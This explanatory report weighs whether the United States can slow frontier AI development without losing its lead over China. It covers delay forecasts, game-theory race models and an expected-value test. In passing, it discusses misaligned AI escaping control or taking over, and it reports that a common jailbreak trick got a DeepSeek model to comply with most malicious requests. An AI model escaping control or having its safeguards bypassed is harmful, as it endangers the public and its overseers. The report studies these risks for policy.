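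Under his speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no accident prompted the decision. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance the frontier to safety projects, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

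*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is 6 to 12 months, six weeks would be between a ninth and a quarter of it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, got a far smaller number. Using its computer model of how AI speeds up AI research, it estimated that the delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because only one training run is delayed by six weeks, while other research and development continue. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods with the models they already have, so the training run that starts in January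 can use whatever they learn in November and December.

Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate also covers only the training delay, so moving 100 people away from capabilities research could add to it. One sceptical reader of the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have been busy refining them anyway, but outsiders can't tell. If the estimate is roughly right, dangerous systems arrive at nearly the same time with or without the delay. China therefore gains almost nothing from it, and any extra safety must come from what Anthropic does with the six weeks.

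### Waiting periods, caps and pauses

The 14-day wait should cause more delay, though it sounds smaller, because it applies to every new frontier model and not just one. Lifland estimated that if a company kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, he estimated delays of about two months for the first milestone and three and a half to five months for the second. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and got 37 days for the 14-day wait and 126 for a 60-day one.

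The delays to the later milestones are longer than the wait because slower research also postpones the next model, which then has to wait in turn. The delays are limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A company could also keep training the new model during the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that would deliberately allow this. The waiting period would start when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and until it ends, staff could use that version only for safety testing. If the rule stopped training too, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate unused, making a sudden jump possible later.

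In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two before AI became critically capable. Waits of this length wouldn't provide that. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the proposal was closer to 85 km/h.

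A limit on compute would do more. Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that auditors check how companies use their chips, and that capabilities research get no more than 15% of them, down from 64% in their example of a company today. They roughly estimated that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", when AI improves itself very quickly, by about a year. A cap slows research at once, while a wait has more effect as AI does more of the research. Two members of the AI Futures Project, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), wrote in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that they would ideally use both.

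The table applies the formula to an eight-month lead, assuming that every American developer slows equally. It uses the upper end of each estimate. The three-year pause is only an example.

| Slowdown | Delay to American progress | Lead left if s = 0 | Lead left if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 3 days | almost 8 months | almost 8 months |
| Rules add 2% to training costs | 6 days | 7.8 months | 7.9 months |
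| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | 6.8 months | 7.4 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | 5 months | 3 months | 5.5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | 1 year | China 4 months ahead | 2 months |
| Full pause | 3 years | China 28 months ahead | China 10 months ahead |

Every delay that American companies have adopted or that Amodei has put a number on is shorter than the lead. The delay from the cap is shorter than the lead only if China borrows heavily, and a pause of several years is longer than the lead even then.

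Some safety work needn't delay capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a lab that divides its chips between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving chips to safety from capabilities research delays new capabilities, but moving them from customers doesn't, so D is zero. In a version of the model where going at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking chips from customers early on cut the chance to 51%. Where the chance started at 25%, it fell to 14%. Taking chips from capabilities research as well improved these results by less than a percentage point. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody knows. The model also assumes the lab's chips are already committed, whereas a real company that turned customers away would have less money to buy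 chips for the following year.

### Could the United States slow down alone?

The boldest answer to the China objection is that America could slow down without China's agreement. *America First* points out that people who accuse Chinese labs of copying American models often warn that China would overtake a slower America. If the accusation is true, the warning is doubtful, because labs that depend on copying the leader can't easily overtake it. American companies could also slow their releases more than their internal work, which would leave less to copy and preserve their lead. The AI Futures Project likewise expected a domestic slowdown to slow China, which would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

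The post's subtitle, that only one country can produce a frontier model, overstates the case. Its author calls the argument speculation and notes that American labs have adopted several techniques that Chinese labs invented. A country that can get within four to eight months of the frontier with far fewer chips could probably close the remaining gap, though more slowly. Holding back releases also has a safety drawback, because the most dangerous work would then happen where outsiders can't see it.

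Parrack made a stronger argument, based on compute. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China, so it could match the amount China uses for research and still have most of its own left. If China's total is one unit and half of it goes to research, the United States could match that and have 8.5 units left for everything else, compared with China's half unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. American developers could put the surplus into safety, security or running AI for the economy and the armed forces. If they began to fall behind, they could speed up again. At 1.9 times China's pace, they would make up a three-month loss in a little over three months.

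This requires the government or the companies to notice in time that the lead is shrinking, and to keep control of the chips. Chinese labs might also pool their compute while competing American companies keep theirs separate. Parrack considered this objection but pointed out that racing loses time too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. A lead is also worth little if China can steal the model weights, so slowing down to give companies time to secure them may protect more of the lead than it uses.

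Amodei still thinks the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. To hold China back by other means, he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in Congress (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Critics who want to keep racing worry about more than how many months of the lead a delay would use up. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that one way to win is to own the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. Chinese developers already lead in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of the Qwen models in six months. Amodei wants somebody to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which nobody can do once people have downloaded it. Leavy's point holds even if the American lead in capability never shrinks, but it is an objection to restricting open-weight models. Delaying the use of a new model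 in research, for instance, wouldn't stop a company from publishing the weights of an older one.

The AI Futures Project has the opposite worry, that the lead is too short. Lifland expected that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The group would have the United States pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. The United States can carry out the first few months of this plan alone, but after that the plan depends on China's response.

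### Does self-improving AI make every month count?

This arithmetic treats months as roughly equal. Many people who fear a slowdown think the coming months will be different, because AI that improves AI will keep accelerating progress and give whoever builds it first a permanent lead. In Krishnan's decision tree, "every month matters" in a close race of this kind, and rules that slow America down are a disaster.

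Such a takeoff may be close. In November METR published a report on how far AI had automated research inside Anthropic. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) took the report as substantial evidence that superintelligence was less than two years away, perhaps arriving in early 2028 if nobody slowed down.

However, the forecasts are sensitive to their assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changed one part of the AI Futures model, how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a higher test score reflects a real improvement. AI that outperforms top experts arrives in June 2027 if this learning is fast and in February 2029 if it is slow. That 20-month gap is more than twice the American lead, so nobody can say with confidence which months would be decisive.

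Faster progress makes a lead of a given length worth more. Suppose that during a takeoff AI systems become twice as capable every month, on some suitable scale. A country four months ahead then has systems 16 times as capable as its rival's. Losing a month reduces that to eight times, but the country still reaches every milestone three months earlier. A delay changes who arrives first only if it is at least as long as the lead.

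A reader of Krishnan's post argued that arriving first need not settle the matter. A lab that is a million times ahead in capability may still be only a few months ahead in time, and a rival that starts improving itself later but faster would overtake it. The reader thought the exception was a leader that uses its advantage to stop others from following, for example by buying up all the chips. A government that has superintelligence a few months before anyone else might have more forceful ways to do that. If so, a three-month lead might work as well as a four-month one, but losing the lead altogether would be far worse than in an ordinary technology race.

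Self-improvement also makes the American advantage in chips matter more, which helps the United States regain lost ground. But s would probably fall, since a Chinese lab whose own models made discoveries would have less need of American ones. A slowdown that America could make alone in 2026 without losing its lead might therefore be riskier once Chinese AI can improve itself, which is a reason to slow down early, if at all.

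## What do models and experiments say about racing and safety?

This report has so far treated the lead as a number of months that a slowdown uses up, but the lead may also affect how carefully developers work. A developer with a comfortable lead has time to test its systems, while one that is barely ahead may skip the tests. Researchers have studied this mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and lately with experiments on people. Their models help show which assumptions lead to a reckless race and which lead to restraint, though they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

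### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the best-known model, which the journal AI & Society published in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, c, which it can't change during the race.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
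- The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so every bit of safety slows a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

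Enmity can be below 1 even between fierce competitors. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster: coming first may not be a large advantage, and a disaster may threaten the wider economy. Between governments, enmity depends on how bad each thinks it would be if the other won.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an edge d. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − d, so overtaking is worth s − d to it. If it stands aside, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that at s × (1 − e). The follower therefore stands aside as long as

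s × (1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest level of safety that won't provoke the follower. That level is d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1.

With an edge of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4. The follower could draw level by cutting its safety to 0.2. But a 20% chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 40% chance of the leader's success, which it values at half as much. Changing the edge or the enmity gives:

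| Edge d | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |

Both sides of the argument about China can use this result. Export controls are meant to increase the American edge, d, and diplomacy is meant to reduce enmity, e. But one policy can affect both. If chip controls doubled the edge and also doubled the enmity, the leader would be no safer than before.

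The model also fits the earlier rule that a delay is safe only if it is shorter than the lead. When enmity is at e = 1, the leader can give up exactly its lead for safety. With less enmity it can give up more, because the follower would rather let a careful leader win than take a greater risk itself.

#### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2:

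| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, risk is always lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team in that position gains little, on average, by cutting corners on safety. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows that cutting corners will decide the race. Public information can be safer than private information when both enmity between teams and the range of their capabilities are small.

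Having more teams in the race usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception is when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting in determining who wins. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The finding about information is a poor argument for secrecy between governments. Each team in this model chooses only once, so no team can use what it learns to reward restraint or punish cheating. Armstrong and his co-authors also warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

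### When rivals can respond to each other

Real developers can change speed at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can move at any speed from 0 (a standstill) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and public preparedness, rises at a rate g, which is slower than the firms' full speed. The firms face no risk while both stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, a disaster can happen that permanently ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

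A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. What the firms do depends on how hazardous a race would be:

| Hazard of racing | What self-interested firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | They race |
| Between the two cutoffs | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g) × α | They pace |

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would do better if both paced. But a leader that slows down while its rival races regardless earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. This difference of only 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

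Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rose to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. With the hazard still at 0.9, both firms would then pace. They would gain less by running ahead of the threshold because the threshold would move faster.

In the middle range, each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever if the other cheats. The longer cheating stays hidden, the weaker this threat is and the harder pacing is to sustain. A firm that races in secret for six months while its rival paces at half speed gains three months of full-speed progress before the rival can respond. Information about whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace therefore makes this race safer, whereas a different kind of information made the one-shot race more dangerous.

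An earlier paper by the same economists is less encouraging about monitoring. It starts from a conversation at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, asked what happens if each firm suspects that its rival is the kind that never stops. In one version of their model, where stopping is permanent and both firms would like to stop at once if the other did, the result depends on trust:

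- If trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes.
- If trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster.
- If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

When trust is moderate, better monitoring can make firms less likely to stop. If a firm would soon find out that its rival had stopped, it can wait for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping at once makes sense again only if monitoring becomes even faster. For the two governments, this suggests that inspections would help least while each believed the other would keep going regardless.

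### How much danger does a race add?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates a "takeoff period" to estimate the danger of racing. The period begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the simulation, three labs in one country each choose how much of their compute to use for capabilities research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

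Each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it creates. Gan calculates how much each extra month of delay must reduce the hazard to be worth accepting. The threshold is 0.25% for the three labs acting together and 8.3% for one racing lab, with the hope of winning the prize accounting for 7.5 percentage points of the latter.

| Scenario | Compute spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
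|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% on its own | 35% at the other two | not given | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row lists assumptions, and the other rows give results. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusted the incentive to win until racing labs chose to spend half their compute on capabilities. One lab slowing down alone achieves only 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. A common rule would also help if the starting risk were lower, cutting a 25% risk to about 4%.

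The benefit of slowing down depends on safety researchers learning something useful every month. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and in Gan's model even labs acting together would not slow down.

Using more compute for safety has a limited effect on risk, because labs that feel safer speed up. When Gan raised the share of compute every lab used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs increased capabilities research to 75%, and the risk fell only to 54%. He therefore expects that the White House accord won't slow the race, because it covers safety controls but not speed.

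A 69-month takeoff would last more than four years longer than the race. The American lead is far too short to allow that, so the common rule has to account for a foreign rival.

### Adding a foreign rival

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leader and doesn't slow down. If the leader stops completely, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it has been borrowing the leader's discoveries and has fewer left to borrow as it gets closer.

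This corrects the simple formula for the lead, which treated the borrowed share of the follower's progress, s, as constant. If borrowing shrinks in line with the gap, and the follower's own research keeps a steady speed, a leader that is L months ahead can stand still for

L × ln(1/(1 − s)) / s months.

With an eight-month lead and s = 0.5, that is about 11 months, whereas the simple formula gives 16. A year-long standstill would then use up the whole lead.

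Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project rather than measuring it, and worked backwards to find that the follower must at first borrow 81% of its progress. The Forethought comparison of labs' compute suggested a share closer to half.

If both countries race in this model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. Pauses during which safety research continues reduce it as follows:

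| Who pauses | For how long | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 80% |
| The leader alone | 12 months | 29% |
| Both | 12 months | 27% |
| Both | 24 months | 7% |
| Both | 36 months | 2.3% |

The leader gets nearly all the benefit of the first year of a pause without the follower's help. It needs an agreement for the second and third years, because if it paused alone for more than 12 months, the follower would overtake it.

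Some rules for American companies could raise the global risk from AI. One rule that Gan tested requires researchers to use an AI model from several months earlier, much like the waiting period that Amodei proposed. If the follower is ignored, the rule lowers the risk posed by the leader's AI from 75% to 68%, but it raises the global risk from 80% to 87%. The delay comes late in the takeoff, letting the follower draw close when AI models are most dangerous. Devoting 5% of compute to capabilities and 25% to safety throughout the takeoff spreads the delay more evenly, and the global risk falls to 41%. This gives some support for caps on compute over waiting periods, though Gan's model treats the leader as a single actor and assumes the follower never changes course.

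#### Why an agreement might not last

Gan then asks when both countries would keep an agreement to pause. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if they race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. So inspections can deter cheating even if they are far from perfect. But at 32%, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so a cautious government would want a better chance of catching cheats in time.

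The agreement gets harder to keep as time passes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme could catch up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. Inspectors would have to work harder to detect the programme in time, and after about 19 months the inspections would cost more than the agreement was worth. Halving their cost extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it means that no agreement can start. If both sides also commit to the same safety research, the agreement can last 25 months.

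A large gap in chips makes the agreement easier to keep. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months using only its own research. That is too little time for the agreement to work at the assumed cost of inspection. Export controls could therefore help sustain an agreement, as well as help the US in a race, if China would still sign one. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the exact dates mean little, but accumulating chips would be a problem for any long pause that didn't also limit them.

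### Do people race the way the models predict?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race game for money. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them, about 44% from South Africa and 11% from Poland.

Each participant ran a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize.

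A player who finished first or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who always chose it, depending on the version of the game.

The results did not support the hypotheses the researchers registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The prize may explain part of this, because in a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice would win the whole prize, at a risk of only 10% even in the most dangerous version.

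The 10% version, which the researchers added later, did change behaviour, with a small to moderate effect (about 0.3 standard deviations). Most of the paper's analysis suggests that Unsafe choices were more common when the risk was low, although one caption has it the other way round.

The main findings come from a search through the data after the experiment. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it too were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it 65% to 70% of the time. The type of analysis the researchers had preregistered showed a smaller effect, 1.3 times, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

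The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. All the factors together explained little of the variation in players' choices.

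This experiment is useful evidence for one step in the race argument, that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves. It is much weaker evidence of how strongly states would do so. Governments decide over months, with advisers and domestic opponents, and they have far more to lose than a small payment. The participants could also see exactly how far ahead a rival was and how much risk it had taken, which governments can't. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the disaster feared from AI would hit both countries. That shared danger might make governments more careful than the participants, unless the governments doubted it was real.

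*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models follow more extreme strategies than people do when they play the game. That would matter if governments or companies relied on such models for strategic advice.

### Where the models fit poorly

In Armstrong's model, whoever finishes the race first determines the outcome for everyone. Gan's main results rest on a similar assumption, that the first country to finish takeoff also ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening to stop its programme. If the follower instead completes its own takeoff, the chance of catastrophe rises from 29% to 94% in the scenario where the leader pauses for 12 months, and from 7% to 79% in the one where both countries pause for two years. The benefit of slowing alone therefore depends heavily on what the winner can do about the loser's AI, or on whether the loser learns to make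 it safe.

What counts as winning also matters for agreements. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would overtake the waiting leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still finish takeoff first, in month 40. Cheating would benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, perhaps for military use. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, there is no finish line, and a lead is worth only the extra profit it brings.

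In Armstrong's model, neither team learns from the other, but Chinese and American developers learn from each other constantly. Leaks keep the follower close, which leaves the leader less room for safety. They also make it harder for either side to pull ahead, which weakens the reason to race. Gan found that in the extreme case, where every lab publishes its capability findings at once, labs slow to the pace of the common rule because nobody can get ahead. Real discoveries leak slowly and only in part, so a lab can still gain a head start by racing. An American policy of publishing all capability findings would also give them to China.

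The models treat safety mainly as a burden. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model on which the experiment builds, choosing safety only puts a team at a disadvantage. A reader in the LessWrong forum thread *ai arms race* objected that teams need some kinds of safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. David Sacks made a similar point when he said that reliability is good business.

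Suppose that in Armstrong's model each unit of safety slows a team by only k units of speed, so that its score is c − k × s. The leader's safety is then d/(k × e), up to 1. In the first example, with an edge of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, halving k from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, just as halving the enmity did. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra time, money or lost performance involved in making a system aligned. Where safety work improves the product, the tax is zero or negative and even a racing developer will do the work. Competition mainly threatens safety work that doesn't improve the product, such as long tests before a model is used or a decision not to use it at all.

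## How bad would it be if China got there first?

In Armstrong's model, a team takes more risks the more it minds losing, so the argument about slowing down depends partly on how much Americans should mind a Chinese win. Amodei makes two separate claims about this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*. The first is that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies carefully prevent, so a Chinese system would be more likely to escape control. The second is that even if those projects avoided the risks, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

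### The case against a Chinese lead

Anthropic made the second claim at more length in its May policy paper. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance, censorship and arrests, which has limited how much they could repress. Powerful AI might do that work instead. The paper's main example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and collect biometric data on a large scale. China also exports this technology, which has helped other autocrats stifle dissent.

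Anthropic expects a military lead in AI to grow, because AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. If a Chinese developer had built a model like Claude Mythos first, the Chinese government would have had access to its hacking abilities first and could have used them against American infrastructure.

Amodei doesn't think that only China would abuse such power. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he doubted that humanity's political systems were mature enough for what AI would bring, and he put AI companies themselves in the next tier of risk (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He also wanted laws in democracies to protect civil liberties from AI (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

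Anthropic cites safety practices to support the first claim, that Chinese systems are more likely to go wrong. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that Chinese models were easier to misuse, but weaker evidence about alignment, because a model that helps a criminal is still doing what its user asks. China's ruling party also guards its power closely, so it has its own reasons to fear an AI it can't control.

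### Putting the two risks in one sum

A simple expected-value test shows how these claims combine. It needs four inputs:

- q is the chance that China gets there first.
- m is the chance that the American system is misaligned.
- r is the chance that the Chinese system is misaligned.
- v is the value of an aligned Chinese system, on a scale where an aligned American system is worth 1 and a misaligned system is worth 0, whoever builds it.

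The value of a policy to the United States is then

(1 − q)(1 − m) + q(1 − r)v.

The first term covers an American win and the second a Chinese one. All the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose r is 0.6 and v is 0.5, and if the United States races, q is 0.1 and m is 0.3. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. Now suppose a delay lowers m to 0.2 but raises q to 0.2. Delay is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, slightly more than racing, even though it doubles the chance that China is first.

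If the delay raised q to 0.25, the two policies would be equally good, and above that racing would be better. If an aligned Chinese system would be worth nothing (v = 0), the break-even point would be lower, at about 0.21. In the table, only one input changes at a time, and q for racing stays at 0.1.

| Change to the example | Delay is better until q reaches |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| An aligned Chinese system is worth nothing (v = 0) | 0.21 |
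| An aligned Chinese system is as good as an American one (v = 1) | 0.33 |
| An aligned Chinese system is much worse than a misaligned one (v = −1) | 0.18 |
| Chinese developers are as careful as racing American ones (r = 0.3) | 0.30 |
| Delay lowers m only to 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Delay lowers m to 0.1 | 0.36 |

The value of a Chinese win, v, matters less than the heated debate about it suggests. With q at 0.2 and r at 0.6, the chance of ending up with an aligned Chinese system is only 8%, so even a large disagreement about v changes the total by a few hundredths. Someone who thinks lasting tyranny is far worse than a loss of control would still accept some delay. How much the delay improves safety matters more than v.

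People disagree about all four inputs. The size of the lead matters most for q, and Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that those who expect pacing to let China win the race misjudge Beijing's capabilities. On m, Amodei expects extra time for alignment work to help a great deal. Supporters of racing reply that researchers learn to align powerful systems mainly by studying them, and will also get help from them, so slowing AI also slows alignment.

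*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) answers that point. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work.) If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next, so they will have learned less by the time a dangerous model arrives. Much safety research also consists of tests that show when a model is dangerous. Those tests are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping when a model fails them.

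The value of v depends on who is judging. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, that spread widely in China in September 2026. Liu imagined two futures, one in which AI makes everybody better off and one in which a few technology companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He asked readers to guess which would follow if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever, and said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it cheaply and openly to everyone. Liu is only one engineer, but if officials in Beijing also think that an American win would be worth little, the same calculation gives them a reason to race.

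### The "entente" and the "suicide race"

In 2024 Amodei proposed what he called an "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking tools. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer to share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the coalition's opponents would become isolated and would eventually do better to take the same deal. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies had a permanent advantage.

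Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, argued against the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024. He distinguished an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He considered the race to AGI a suicide race because he thought developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He expected that if the West adopted the strategy, China would almost certainly respond in kind, and both would cut corners.

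The test already gives a misaligned system a value of zero whoever builds it. Tegmark goes further and thinks misalignment is very likely, so m and r are both close to 1 and it hardly matters who wins. Suppose that racing means m = 0.9, delay lowers it to 0.8, and r is 0.95. Racing is then worth only 0.09, and delay is better until the chance of China being first reaches 61%.

Amodei agrees that people could lose control of AI but thinks careful developers probably won't. One reader of Tegmark's post thought the main disagreement was whether loss of control was a bigger danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader guessed that Amodei thought authoritarian rule was much more likely than extinction if nobody acted to prevent it, while many people who worry about AI think the opposite. Tegmark replied that nobody should launch AGI without a numerical limit on the risk, since regulators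 insist on one for less dangerous machines. He said a jet engine's chance of failure must be below 0.0001% per hour, and a nuclear reactor's chance of meltdown must be below 0.0001% per year.

His alternative was to develop "tool AI" at full speed. By this he meant systems that people can control and use for specific goals, such as finding drugs or driving cars. Companies would have to show that AGI was safe before deploying it or developing versions that might prove uncontrollable. If tools can supply most of the benefits, as he believes, the test's choice between racing and delay leaves out a better option.

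Tegmark expected each country to adopt such rules out of self-interest, as countries have done for medicines and aircraft. This expectation is the weakest part of his plan. Unlike banning an unsafe medicine, banning AGI might give a rival army an advantage, at least in the view of anyone who thinks AGI can be controlled.

By 2026 Amodei had dropped the call to scale up quickly, but he kept the other half of the strategy, denying China advanced chips.

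### What could go wrong if America wins

The test gives an aligned American system the highest possible value. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to think this is too high. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and alignment removes only the first, a takeover by misaligned AI. Whoever controls an aligned system might use it to dominate others. A rival might start a war to stop the system being finished. Rapid changes might together overwhelm society. Competition might also push people to gradually hand over power to AI systems, even if each system did what its owner wanted. Laws, treaties and public debate are the main defences against these four dangers, and they take time.

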